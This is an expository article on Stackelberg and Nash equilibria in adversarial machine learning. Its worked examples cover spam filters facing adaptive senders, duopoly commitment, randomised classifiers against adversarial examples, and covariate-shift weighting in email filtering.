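# Stackelberg games in adversarial learning: modelling a data generator who sees the model first

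## The learner, the data generator and the order of play

A Stackelberg game has two players. The leader commits to an action, and the follower sees that action before choosing its own. Economists use the game to model markets. In machine learning, it describes situations where someone has a reason to evade a predictive model. For example, spammers can study a spam filter and adapt to it, so the mail the filter later receives depends partly on the filter itself. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) treated the filter's provider as the leader and the senders of mail as the follower, and worked out which filter the provider should choose if the senders respond as well as they can.

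### A filter trained on last year's mail

Suppose an email provider has kept last year's messages, each with a label $y$: $+1$ for spam, $-1$ for legitimate mail. It wants a rule that labels next year's messages. A common choice is a linear classifier, which turns a message $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ (say, a 1 for every dictionary word that occurs in it and a 0 for every word that doesn't), multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and labels the message spam if the total is positive:

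$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\big(w^\top \phi(x)\big).$$

Choosing a filter then means choosing the weights $w$. To compare one set of weights with another, the provider needs a loss function $\ell$, which puts a number on how badly a score $z = w^\top\phi(x)$ fits the true label. Counting errors would be the obvious loss, but minimising that count is computationally intractable in general, so practitioners use something better behaved, such as the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - yz)$. It is zero when the score lies on the right side by a margin of at least 1 and grows steadily as the score moves the wrong way. Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights, so that the filter doesn't fit the accidents of one year's sample. Put together, training solves

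$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(w^\top\phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Every message in that formula is from last year, but the provider cares about the average loss on next year's mail. The sum over old messages is a sensible estimate of that loss only if old and new messages come from the same probability distribution. Most learning methods make this assumption, and it often does little harm, as when a post office uses a scanner to read handwriting, because people don't change how they write in response to the scanner.

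With spam, the assumption fails because senders can change their messages in response to the filter. Suppose training gives the word "lottery" a weight of 3. A sender who finds this out writes "l0ttery" instead, and the message's score drops by 3. Adding words typical of office mail, which have negative weights, lowers the score further. The filter still sorts last year's mail as well as before, but senders now have most reason to avoid the words with the largest positive weights, which contributed most to identifying spam in training.

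Mail changes for other reasons too, such as new products and new slang, and a provider can mostly keep up with that kind of drift by collecting fresher messages. A reaction to the filter is harder to deal with because the future distribution depends on $w$. Each filter the provider might deploy would lead to different future mail, and none of the messages collected beforehand are responses to the filter under consideration. Brückner (2012), in the doctoral thesis *Prediction Games*, which incorporates the 2011 paper, calls this the adversarial prediction problem and gives examples outside email. Credit card fraudsters adjust the amounts they charge and the types of business where they charge them to avoid triggering the card company's alarms. Viruses become resistant to the drugs that a model of therapy success has recommended. A virus has no intentions, but the problem requires only that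 the data depend on the deployed model.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the general distinction by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's path depends on its mass and the slope, but a person may step aside or hit back, depending on what he expects you to do. Ordinary training treats spam senders like the rock, as if what they send did not depend on how they expect the model to classify it.

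### Two players with different costs

The learner is the party that chooses the predictive model, and the data generator is the party that produces the data the model will face. In the spam case, the learner is the email provider, and the data generator is everyone who sends mail, including honest senders, treated as a single player. Brückner justifies this by arguing that senders don't compete with one another, since a newsletter publisher and a spammer both lose when the filter blocks their messages. This assumption is convenient but not quite true, because two spammers selling the same pills presumably compete for readers. However, it mostly leaves out rivalry over customers, while the game is about getting past the filter.

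Each player chooses an action. The learner's action $a_L$ is a set of weights, and the data generator's action $a_D$ is a way of altering its messages. Once both have acted, the learner bears a cost $\theta_L(a_L, a_D)$ and the data generator bears a cost $\theta_D(a_L, a_D)$. Because both costs depend on both actions, a filter can only be best given some assumption about what the senders will do.

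Brückner and Scheffer argue that the learner's and data generator's aims conflict but are not exact opposites. Much of the earlier work on robust classifiers treated the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. This is the simplest assumption and the worst case, since the data generator wants whatever hurts the learner most. In spam filtering, a fraudster wants profit from phished account details, while the email provider wants to catch nearly all spam and block almost no legitimate mail. If the filter blocks a customer's invoice, the provider suffers but the fraudster earns nothing. The time a fraudster spends rewriting his templates is a loss to him but no benefit to the provider. When the mail is legitimate, the sender and the provider both want it delivered.

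A small example with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. The learner can deploy a strict or a lenient filter, and the data generator can keep its current template or rewrite it. Rewriting adds 2 to the data generator's loss, plus another 1 if the filter is strict, because a strict filter still stops some of the rewritten mail. Each player prefers a lower loss.

| | Data generator keeps the template | Data generator rewrites the template |
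|---|---|---|
| **Strict filter** | learner 1, data generator 4 | learner 4, data generator 3 |
| **Lenient filter** | learner 2, data generator 1 | learner 5, data generator 2 |

The costs in the four cells add up to 5, 7, 3 and 7, so this is not a zero-sum game, and some outcomes are worse than others for both players. A learner that assumed the worst would expect a rewrite in either case and deploy the strict filter, because its own cost would then be 4 instead of 5. But a data generator that follows its own costs would keep the template against the lenient filter, since its cost is 1 if it keeps the template and 2 if it rewrites.

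### Best responses and two kinds of equilibrium

A best response is an action that gives a player the lowest cost against a given action of the other. For the data generator, the set of best responses to $a_L$ is

$$R_D(a_L) = \big\{a_D : \theta_D(a_L, a_D) \le \theta_D(a_L, a_D') \text{ for every available } a_D'\big\},$$

and the learner's set $R_L(a_D)$ has the same form with the roles exchanged. In the table the data generator's best response to the strict filter is to rewrite, and its best response to the lenient filter is to keep the template. The learner's best response is the strict filter in both columns.

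A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions $(a_L^*, a_D^*)$, each a best response to the other:

$$a_L^* \in R_L(a_D^*) \quad\text{and}\quad a_D^* \in R_D(a_L^*).$$

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its cost by changing only its own action. The table has one such pair of actions, the strict filter with the rewritten template, which costs the learner 4 and the data generator 3. Other games have several Nash equilibria, and the players may fail to coordinate if each aims at a different one. Some games have none when each player must choose a definite action. In the Stanford entry's example, a fugitive must cross one of three bridges while a pursuer waits at one of them. The pursuer can work out any reason the fugitive has for picking a bridge, so no pair of choices is stable.

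The Stackelberg equilibrium drops the requirement that the leader's action be a best response. It asks what the leader should commit to, given that the follower will see the commitment and answer optimally. The method for finding it is backward induction, which starts from the last move:

1. For each action the leader might take, find the follower's best response. In the example, strict leads to a rewrite and lenient leads to an unchanged template.
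2. Compare the leader's costs along those responses only, and pick the lowest. Strict costs the learner 4 and lenient costs it 2, so the learner deploys the lenient filter, the data generator keeps its template, and they pay 2 and 1.

In symbols, Brückner and Scheffer's leader chooses

$$a_L^* \in \arg\min_{a_L} \; \max_{a_D \in R_D(a_L)} \theta_L(a_L, a_D),$$

and the equilibrium is $a_L^*$ together with a best response to it. The inner maximum is there for ties. If the follower has several equally good responses, this leader prepares for the one it likes least. Brückner's thesis states the general definition the other way, with ties going in the leader's favour. The choice can matter. If keeping and rewriting cost the data generator the same against the lenient filter, a pessimistic leader would count that filter at 5 and go strict, while an optimistic one would count it at 2. Under the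 conditions of Brückner and Scheffer's main theorem the difference disappears, because all of the follower's best responses then cost the learner the same.

In the example, the Stackelberg outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. If the learner could switch to the strict filter while the template stayed unchanged, its cost would be only 1. The learner can secure the Stackelberg cost of 2 only if it is committed to the lenient filter and the data generator can see that it is. The outcome also depends on step 1, where the learner predicts the data generator's response from the costs it has attributed to the generator. If the generator's cost of rewriting were 0.5 instead of 2, its best response to the lenient filter would be to rewrite, and the learner's cost would be 5, the highest of any cell.

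### "Simultaneous" means unseen

Game theorists call a game simultaneous when each player acts without seeing the other's action, even if they act at different times. Suppose a provider installs its spam filter on Monday and spammers write their templates on Thursday. The game is simultaneous if the spammers can only guess how the filter works. If they have been able to inspect it by Thursday, the provider is a leader and they are followers.

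The table shows how much the outcome can depend on whether the data generator sees the filter. If the filter is hidden but the players, costs and timing stay the same, the learner may still install the lenient filter on Monday, but the data generator cannot react to it and can only predict what the learner chose. The strict filter gives the learner a lower cost whatever the template, so the data generator expects strict and rewrites the template. The learner can work this out too, so it does best to install the strict filter. The costs then rise from 2 and 1 to 4 and 3.

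Brückner and Scheffer point out that an adversary may be able to probe even an unpublished filter, for instance by sending messages to its own account and noting which ones arrive. This undermines any analysis that assumes the model stays hidden, and it is why they made the learner the leader.

### From markets to mail

The leader and follower come from *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*, a 1934 book on markets by the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. He observes in its opening pages that economists understood markets with a single seller or very many competitors much better than the forms in between (von Stackelberg, 2011, translated into English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium*). With two sellers, each one's best decision depends on the other's. In the model that now carries his name, one firm sets its output first and the other observes it and adjusts.

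The economist Eric Maskin, in an endorsement of von Stackelberg's book, credits the model with anticipating subgame perfect equilibrium, the later and more general idea that a plan must remain optimal at every stage of a game that a player might reach. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the two-stage case. Von Stackelberg himself seems to have been less interested in equilibrium than this suggests. Egbert, Sedlarski and Todorov, in *Foundations of Contemporary Economics*, summarise his theory as one of unstable markets, where the interplay of firms rarely settles into a stable equilibrium. Machine learning has taken the order of moves from his work.

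In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer studied the version of this game in which both players move simultaneously, with a Nash equilibrium as the solution. In 2011 they let the data generator see the model before moving, and called the result the Stackelberg prediction game. They penalised the data generator for changing its messages and, under certain conditions, reduced the two-stage problem to a single optimisation problem that can be tackled with standard software. They then trained filters on old mail from four collections and tested them on later messages.

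## What committing first gains and costs

In the filter example, the learner's loss was 2 when the data generator could see its filter and 4 when the data generator had to guess. In other games, a player does worse when its choice is seen, so a modeller needs to know what the gain depends on. Von Stackelberg's two competing firms are the easiest case to calculate. The numbers in this case are profits, so higher is better.

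### Two firms in one market

Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is $120 - q_1 - q_2$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the quantities they sell. Firm 1 earns $q_1(120 - q_1 - q_2)$. For a given $q_2$, its profit is highest at $q_1 = (120 - q_2)/2$, and firm 2's best response is the same formula with $q_1$ and $q_2$ swapped. When neither firm sees the other's quantity, a Nash equilibrium must satisfy both formulas. The solution is 40 units each, which makes the price 40 and each firm's profit 1,600.

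Now let firm 1 choose first, in full view of firm 2. Firm 2 still responds with $(120 - q_1)/2$, but firm 1 can now put that response into its own profit:

$$q_1\Big(120 - q_1 - \frac{120 - q_1}{2}\Big) = q_1\Big(60 - \frac{q_1}{2}\Big).$$

The leader's profit is largest at $q_1 = 60$. Firm 2 then produces 30 units, the price falls to 30, and the leader earns 1,800 while the follower earns 900.

The leader earns 200 more than in simultaneous play, and the follower earns 700 less, even though the follower has more information. The follower would do better if it could prove that it hadn't seen the leader's choice. It could also threaten to produce 60 units itself and drive the price to zero, but once the leader's 60 units are on the market, carrying out the threat would cost the follower its profit of 900, so the leader has no reason to believe it.

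Firm 1's advantage depends on being unable to change its output later. Once firm 2 has chosen 30 units, firm 1's best response would be to cut back to 45, which would earn it 2,025. A learner that can retrain its model has the same incentive to revise its choice. The advantage also depends on firm 2 seeing the 60 units. If firm 2 doesn't see them and produces the usual 40, the price is 20 and firm 1 earns 1,200, which is less than it would have made by producing 40.

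Brückner illustrates the difference between the two orders of play by plotting each player's best response as a curve. The Nash equilibria are the points where the curves cross. A leader can choose any point on the follower's curve, and it picks the one where a contour line of its own cost just touches that curve. In Brückner's example, where both players choose a number between 0 and 1, the curves cross three times, and one crossing gives both players a higher cost than another. Players who move simultaneously could end up at the worse crossing. A leader can avoid it because its visible choice determines the follower's response.

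### Committing to a coin toss

A firm that chooses a quantity makes a pure commitment, because it commits to a single action. A leader may do better with a mixed commitment, in which it commits to a probability distribution over actions. The follower knows the probabilities but not which action will be drawn. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) illustrate this with the game below, where the leader picks the row and the leader's payoff is listed first.

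| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top gives the leader a higher payoff than Bottom whichever column the follower picks. When both players move at once, the follower therefore expects Top and picks Left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader visibly commits to Bottom, the follower switches to Right, which gives it 1 instead of 0, and the leader gets 3.

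Now suppose the leader plays Bottom with probability $p$ and Top otherwise. Left then pays the follower $1 - p$ and Right pays it $p$. There are two cases to compare:

1. If $p \le \tfrac12$, Left is a best response, and the leader gets $2(1-p) + p = 2 - p$. The best the leader can do here is 2, at $p = 0$.
2. If $p \ge \tfrac12$, Right is a best response, and the leader gets $4(1-p) + 3p = 4 - p$. The best it can do here is 3.5, at $p = \tfrac12$.

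So the leader should play Top and Bottom with equal probability. It needs just enough Bottom to make Right worthwhile for the follower, and it can put the remaining probability on Top, which gives it a higher payoff. The same procedure works for any finite game. For each of the follower's actions, find the leader's best mixture among those that make this action a best response, then take the best of the results. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, extend Conitzer and Sandholm's work to leaders who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome.

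The draw has to stay hidden from the follower. If the follower could see it, the follower would answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right, and the leader would average 2.5, less than it gets by committing to Bottom.

Mixing also helps in the filter example, where the learner reached a cost of 2 by committing to the lenient filter. Suppose it instead commits to using the strict filter on a random share $s$ of messages and the lenient filter on the rest. The data generator's cost is then $1 + 3s$ if it keeps the template and $2 + s$ if it rewrites it, so keeping is a best response as long as $s \le \tfrac12$. If the data generator keeps the template, the learner's cost is $2 - s$, which falls to 1.5 at $s = \tfrac12$. The data generator's cost rises from 1 to 2.5.

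*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that if a pure commitment and the follower's response do not form a Nash equilibrium, some mixed commitment is better for the leader. The result covers two-player games with finitely many actions that are non-degenerate, which among other things rules out ties in the follower's response to a pure commitment. Without an equilibrium, the leader has another action with a higher payoff against the same response. Because the follower strictly prefers its response, the leader can mix in a little of that action without changing the response, and keep part of the gain. The lenient filter with the unchanged template was not a Nash equilibrium, so some mixture had to beat it.

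### Why a visible leader can match the Nash outcome

In each of these games the leader did at least as well as in Nash play. The general argument needs two conditions, and it is easiest to write in the learner's and data generator's costs, where lower is better. Suppose that the follower has a unique best response $r(a_L)$ to every leader action. Let $(a_L^N, a_D^N)$ be a Nash equilibrium in which $a_L^N$ is an action the leader can commit to. Then

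$$\min_{a_L} \theta_L\big(a_L, r(a_L)\big) \;\le\; \theta_L\big(a_L^N, r(a_L^N)\big) \;=\; \theta_L\big(a_L^N, a_D^N\big).$$

The left side is the cost of the leader's best commitment (if no commitment attains the minimum, the leader can still get arbitrarily close to it). The inequality holds because the leader can choose $a_L^N$. The equality holds because $a_D^N$ is the only best response to $a_L^N$.

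So a leader who plays its Nash action and lets the follower see it still gets its Nash cost. In the filter example, a follower who sees the strict filter rewrites its template, and the learner's cost is 4, the same as in simultaneous play. The learner's gain from committing first comes from switching to another filter.

A provider that has managed to keep its filter secret may still do better not to publish it. The comparison is with a Nash equilibrium, where the senders have correctly worked out what filter to expect, and real senders may not have. If they are still using their old template, the learner's loss from a secret strict filter is only 1, and publishing the filter would raise it to 4.

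The condition that the leader can commit to its Nash action also matters. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the leader wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the leader commits to one side, the follower picks the other and the leader loses 1. The only Nash equilibrium has both players tossing fair coins, for an average payoff of 0. A leader who commits to heads with probability $p$ gets $-|2p - 1|$ on average, because the follower picks the less likely side, so committing to a fair coin also gives the leader 0. A provider that must deploy one fixed filter may be in the same position as a leader who must choose heads or tails outright.

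### When the follower is indifferent

Uniqueness is the condition that fails more easily, because an optimal mixture often leaves the follower indifferent. At $p = \tfrac12$ in Conitzer and Sandholm's game, Left and Right both give the follower a payoff of 0.5, but the leader gets 3.5 if the follower chooses Right and only 1.5 if it chooses Left.

Game theorists often call a Stackelberg equilibrium strong in the optimistic version, where the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and weak in the pessimistic version. According to *Computing a Pessimistic Stackelberg Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, the distinction has been customary since von Stengel and Zamir's work on mixed commitments.

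The optimistic assumption is harmless in this game. If the leader plays Bottom with probability 0.51, Right is strictly better for the follower and the leader still gets 3.49. A pessimistic leader can get as close to 3.5 as it likes in this way but never reaches it, so it has no best commitment. The optimistic definition avoids this technical problem by counting the limit as an equilibrium.

Some ties don't break under a small adjustment, though. In the next game, the follower gets 0 whatever happens.

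| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Top and Left form a Nash equilibrium that gives the leader a payoff of 3. An optimistic leader commits to Top and also expects 3. A pessimistic leader expects Right whatever it does, so it commits to Bottom and gets 1. With ties like these, a pessimistic leader can therefore get less than it would in a Nash equilibrium, which the inequality ruled out when the follower's best response is unique. Brückner writes that if a Stackelberg game has several equilibria, they all give the leader the same payoff. This follows from his optimistic definition, under which the leader's only equilibrium payoff here is 3. If the follower may break ties in any way, the leader's payoff can be anything from 1 to 3.

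von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, analysed finite games with mixed commitments completely, including games with ties of this kind. Their main result is that leading is an advantage when one compares the leader's possible payoffs as a set: they are at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game, and also in the correlated equilibria, where a mediator privately advises each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice. The comparison has to be between sets because both games can have several equilibria. In the last table both sets run from 1 to 3, so leading gains nothing there, and an unlucky leader can still get less than a lucky player in the simultaneous game.

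For a spam filter, this means that when a data generator has several equally easy ways to evade the filter, the learner can't tell from how hard each one is which the generator will choose. This makes the generator difficult to model, at least if some of those ways hurt the learner more than others.

### When the order makes no difference

Ties between the follower's best responses are harmless in a zero-sum game, because responses that give the follower the same cost also give the leader the same cost. Let $\theta$ be the learner's cost, so that the data generator's cost is $-\theta$. If the learner moves first, it can hold its cost to $\min_{a_L}\max_{a_D}\theta(a_L, a_D)$. If the data generator moves first, it can push the learner's cost up to $\max_{a_D}\min_{a_L}\theta(a_L, a_D)$. The second value is never larger than the first, because each player does at least as well when it can react.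 In many zero-sum games the two values are equal, so the order of play doesn't matter.

The two numbers are equal if the game has a saddle point, a pair $(a_L^*, a_D^*)$ for which

$$\theta(a_L^*, a_D) \;\le\; \theta(a_L^*, a_D^*) \;\le\; \theta(a_L, a_D^*) \quad\text{for all } a_L, a_D.$$

The first inequality means that if the learner reveals $a_L^*$, its loss is at most $\theta(a_L^*, a_D^*)$. The second means that if the data generator reveals $a_D^*$, the learner's loss is at least that much. Neither player therefore gains from seeing the other's move or loses from revealing its own. In a zero-sum game, a saddle point is the same as a Nash equilibrium.

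Order matters in matching pennies with pure actions because the game has no saddle point. The leader's loss is 1 if it moves first and $-1$ if it moves second. If both players can mix, each flipping a fair coin is a saddle point, and the leader's expected loss is 0 in either order. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a saddle point in mixed actions for every zero-sum game with finitely many actions.

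If a modeller makes the worst-case assumption and the game has a saddle point, the modeller can therefore ignore whether spammers have seen the filter. Without that assumption, which Brückner and Scheffer rejected for spam, the order of play can change the outcome, as it did with the strict and lenient filters.

### Randomised classifiers

A pure commitment can be worse than a randomised one in image classification. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a classifier mislabel it. In the zero-sum game over such examples, the learner picks a classifier, and an attacker moves each input by at most a distance $\varepsilon$ to raise the learner's loss. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, showed that their version of this game has no Nash equilibrium if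 both players must act deterministically, and that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one does better. They left open whether an equilibrium exists when the players may randomise. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't directly settle this, because both players have infinitely many actions.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, settled most of that question for an attacker who can move each point by at most $\varepsilon$. In their first example, half of the data are negative and lie at 0 on a line, and the other half are positive, split evenly between $-1$ and $1$. The classifier $f_1$ labels a point positive if it lies to the left of $-\tfrac12$, and $f_2$ does so if it lies to the right of $\tfrac12$. Each misses one of the two positive groups, so without an attack each has an error rate of $\tfrac14$.

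If the attacker can move every point by up to 1, it can move all the positive points to 0, where both classifiers label them negative. It can move the negative points to $-1$ if the learner has deployed $f_1$, or to $1$ if the learner has deployed $f_2$. Either way, every point is misclassified and the error rate is 1. If the learner tosses a fair coin between $f_1$ and $f_2$, the positive points are still misclassified, but the attacker has to guess where to move the negative ones and is right half the time. The error rate drops to $\tfrac34$.

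The game over the negative points is matching pennies again. If the attacker always moved them to 1, the learner could switch to $f_1$ and cut its error rate to $\tfrac12$. If the attacker also tosses a coin, no mixture of the two classifiers has an error rate below $\tfrac34$, and the two coin tosses form a mixed Nash equilibrium.

The size of this gain depends on which classifiers the learner may use. A third classifier that labels every point negative gets all the positive points wrong and all the negative ones right, wherever the attacker moves them, so its error rate is $\tfrac12$ without any randomness. The example shows that a mixture can beat each of its members, but a larger set of classifiers might contain a single one that beats the mixture. Meunier and colleagues note that an optimal deterministic classifier exists if the classes are far enough apart, and that nobody had yet established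 exactly when randomisation is necessary.

Their general theorem allows any distribution $\mu$ over classifiers $\theta$ (here the symbol stands for a classifier's parameters, not for a cost) and any distribution $Q$ of altered data that the attacker can reach from the original distribution. It says that

$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big] \;=\; \max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big].$$

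On the left the attacker knows the learner's mixture, and on the right the attacker chooses without knowing it. The loss $\ell$ must be non-negative, bounded, measurable and upper semi-continuous (its value at a point is never lower than the values it approaches nearby). Counting errors meets these conditions if each classifier's score varies continuously with the input and a score of exactly zero counts as an error. Under these conditions the attacker always has an optimal distribution. The learner may only be able to get arbitrarily close to its optimum, which makes the equilibrium approximate, but the equilibrium is exact when the set of classifiers is finite. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the existence result to a slightly different formulation of the game.

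In this game, a learner using a randomised classifier loses essentially nothing by letting the attacker see its probabilities, but it does lose if the attacker sees the draw. In the example, an attacker who knew whether $f_1$ or $f_2$ was about to label its input would push the error rate back up to 1. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection that randomising gives. If the classifier is drawn afresh for each copy of a spam message, and each copy gets through with probability $\tfrac12$, a spammer who sends five copies has a 31 in 32 chance that at least one arrives. The average loss in the theorem treats the five copies as separate messages, so it doesn't measure the advantage to a spammer who needs only one to arrive.

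Finding a good mixture is harder than proving that one exists. For a finite set of classifiers, Meunier and colleagues repeatedly compute the attacker's best response to the current mixture, then shift probability away from the classifiers that perform worst against it. The mixture's risk converges to the optimum, up to the error in the computed attack, but computing that attack exactly is usually intractable. In a test with ten random linear classifiers on artificial two-dimensional data, the best mixture beat the best single classifier only when the attacker could move points by more than 2.

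Meunier and colleagues also trained mixtures of neural networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images. The baseline was adversarial training, which fits a single network to images altered by an attack algorithm. The mixtures beat it by a little more than 1% in accuracy under attack and lost no accuracy on unaltered images, but training two networks took about four times as long as the baseline, and four networks took about twelve times as long. Each result was the better of two runs, and they say it is hard to draw precise conclusions. Pinot and colleagues had reported a much larger gain on the same images, with 0.55 accuracy against 0.42 for adversarial training. Both groups measured accuracy against particular attack algorithms, and a true best response might lower it further.

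*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a randomised mixture's risk under attack is never higher than that of its worst member. The attacker must choose one alteration to use against all the members, so it can't do more damage on average than an attack tailored to each. A deterministic classifier that adds up its members' scores has no such guarantee, and the paper constructs a case where the combination is worse than every member.

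A provider may still object to a filter that delivers an invoice on Monday and blocks the same invoice on Tuesday. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) removes the randomness by making a number of draws in advance, keeping them fixed, and labelling each input by majority vote among them. With enough draws, this deterministic classifier has an adversarial loss close to that of the random one, in a sense the paper makes precise. Voting works well where the random classifier is right well over half the time. In Meunier and colleagues' example, it is right exactly half the time on the attacked negative points, so the majority vote matches whichever of $f_1$ and $f_2$ was drawn more often. An attacker who sees that classifier can again make it mislabel everything.

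## Deciding which order of play fits the application

To use either kind of equilibrium, a modeller has to decide who moves first in the application at hand. This depends on what each side knows when it acts, and three questions usually settle it:

1. Can the data generator inspect or query the model before it must act?
2. Can it still change its data once it has learned something about the model?
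3. Can the learner look at the new data and revise its model before those data do harm?

If the first two answers are yes and the third is no, the learner leads. If the data generator can't take its data back and the learner can still adjust to it, the data generator leads. If neither side learns the other's choice in time to use it, the game is simultaneous. When both sides can keep reacting and the learner retrains on whatever data it receives, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, recommend modelling a repeated simultaneous game.

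### Three ways to run a mail filter

Brückner has an example of each order in his thesis, and all three come from email, so "spam filtering" is not one game.

In outbound filtering, a provider checks the mail that its own customers send. A spammer with an account there has to guess what the filter will catch, because the provider is likely to block the account after a bad guess. The provider also has to guess, because if it lets spam out, other providers may blacklist its server and stop accepting its honest customers' mail. Neither side has time to wait for the other, so Brückner treats the game as simultaneous. This seems right as long as accounts are hard to replace. If they are easy to replace, a spammer can learn about the filter from each blocked account before sending more mail, and the simultaneous game may no longer fit.

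In the second example, a security company releases a filter to users' machines on a fixed schedule. The filter does not change between releases, so senders can adapt to it, and the company has to pick one that will still work after they have adapted. This makes the company the leader, committed to each filter until the next release.

The third example is inbound filtering on the provider's own server. The provider may reject some mail on arrival, for instance from blacklisted addresses, but it needn't classify the rest until customers fetch it. Mail that arrives overnight often stays on the server until morning. By then the senders can't change it, and the provider can study the whole batch before choosing a filter. But it has few or no labels for these messages because customers haven't yet said which ones are spam.

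Here the data generator leads, but there isn't much of a game left. Brückner takes the batch as fixed and asks how to classify it, not which messages the senders should have chosen given how the provider will react. A year earlier, Brückner and Scheffer had set this order of play aside because an adversary who discloses its changes in advance hardly behaves like an adversary, and because a learner who knows the changes only has to solve a simple optimisation problem. The first objection doesn't apply to the overnight mailbox, since senders disclose their messages by sending them. The second is weaker there, because without labels the learner's problem isn't so simple.

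### Covariate shift

In the third case, the learner faces covariate shift. The distribution of the inputs, $p(x)$, differs between the old data and the new, but the probability of each label given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For mail, senders change what they send, but recipients would still judge any given message as they did before.

If that holds, the provider can estimate a filter's loss on the new mail from the old labelled mail by giving each old message a weight:

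$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[\ell(w^\top\phi(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\kappa(x)\,\ell(w^\top\phi(x), y)\big], \qquad \kappa(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

A kind of message that made up 10% of the old mail and makes up 30% of the new gets a weight of 3. Estimating the two densities separately is hard when $\phi(x)$ has thousands of entries, but the provider only needs their ratio. It can train a second classifier to tell old messages from new ones, which requires no spam labels. If $q(x)$ is the probability this classifier assigns to $x$ being old, then $\kappa(x)$ is proportional to $1/q(x) - 1$. With equal numbers of old and new messages, the kind in the example has $q = \tfrac14$, so its weight is $1/q - 1 = 3$.

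The method also requires that every kind of message that can occur in the new mail had some chance of occurring in the old mail, because weighting cannot make up for missing examples.

Brückner compared four such weighting methods with ordinary unweighted training on four collections of mail. He trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of a collection, tested it on samples from 20 later periods, and repeated the procedure 20 times. Weighting brought a significant improvement on only one of the four collections, which consisted of mailing-list messages. This was disappointing because the same methods had beaten unweighted training in other fields.

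He suspects that the new mail broke the last requirement. If last year's spam advertised watches and this year's advertises drugs, giving more weight to some of the watch advertisements doesn't help the filter recognise the drug ones. The weighting methods also differed considerably in which old messages they weighted more heavily, as one would expect if the data contained little evidence for choosing among them. A provider can check for this in advance. If the second classifier separates old mail from new almost without error, hardly any old messages resemble the new ones.

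Weighting also wastes data. Brückner measures the loss by the effective sample size, $n^2 / \sum_i \kappa_i^2$, where the weights $\kappa_i$ add up to $n$. If 100 of 400 messages have weight 4 and the others have weight 0, the effective sample size is 100. In his experiments, most of the methods typically lost between 20% and 50% of the sample. The lost data can't fully explain the results, because on the mailing-list collection his own method also lost part of its sample and still did significantly better than the others.

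### When the learner should play its Nash action

If the game is simultaneous, the learner needs a reason to expect the data generator to play its part of a Nash equilibrium. Brückner and Scheffer give three conditions that together are sufficient:

1. The data generator is rational and plays a Nash action itself.
2. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.
3. The data generator has no information about the model when it produces its data.

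Brückner and colleagues add that each player must know both cost functions and all the available actions. This is a strong assumption for a spammer, who would have to know how the provider weighs a lost invoice against a delivered advertisement.

Uniqueness is the only one of these conditions that can be checked by hand. Brückner and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if, among other things, the two players' loss functions have the same curvature and the penalties on large weights and on altered data are strong enough. Kanzow had found a mistake in the proof of the 2009 theorem that theirs replaces. The new theorem seems to require stronger penalties than necessary, since the equilibrium in Brückner's experiments was still unique when the penalties were below the required strength by a factor of up to 4.

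Brückner and Scheffer warn that if any of their three conditions fails, the Nash action is not guaranteed to be optimal, and the learner may be "ill-advised" to play it. The risk is smaller than this suggests when the third condition fails. If the data generator sees the learner's Nash filter and has a single best response to it, the inequality for leaders implies that the learner still incurs only its Nash cost.

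The same 2011 paper proves that the best response is unique in its model. The data generator's cost is a convex loss plus the squared distance between the original and altered messages, measured on their features $\phi(x)$. This sum is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum for any fixed $w$. Several messages may share the features at that minimum, but the filter gives them all the same score, so it makes no difference to the learner which one arrives. A learner who plays the Nash action where the data generator can see it therefore incurs no extra loss, but misses the gain it could have had from a better commitment.

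When there are several Nash equilibria, a visible model can even help with the second condition, because a data generator who sees the learner's strategy from one equilibrium will respond with the matching strategy. A learner who plays a Nash strategy has a more serious problem if the opponent is irrational or the learner has misjudged the opponent's costs. The opponent may then respond differently from how the learner computed, whether or not the filter is visible.

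The opposite mistake is to choose a filter as a leader when nobody can see it. In the example with the strict and the lenient filter, the learner's costs are as follows if a data generator who can't see the filter expects the strict one:

| | Data generator sees the filter | Data generator can't see the filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict filter (Nash action)** | 4 | 4 |
| **Lenient filter (Stackelberg action)** | 2 | 5 |

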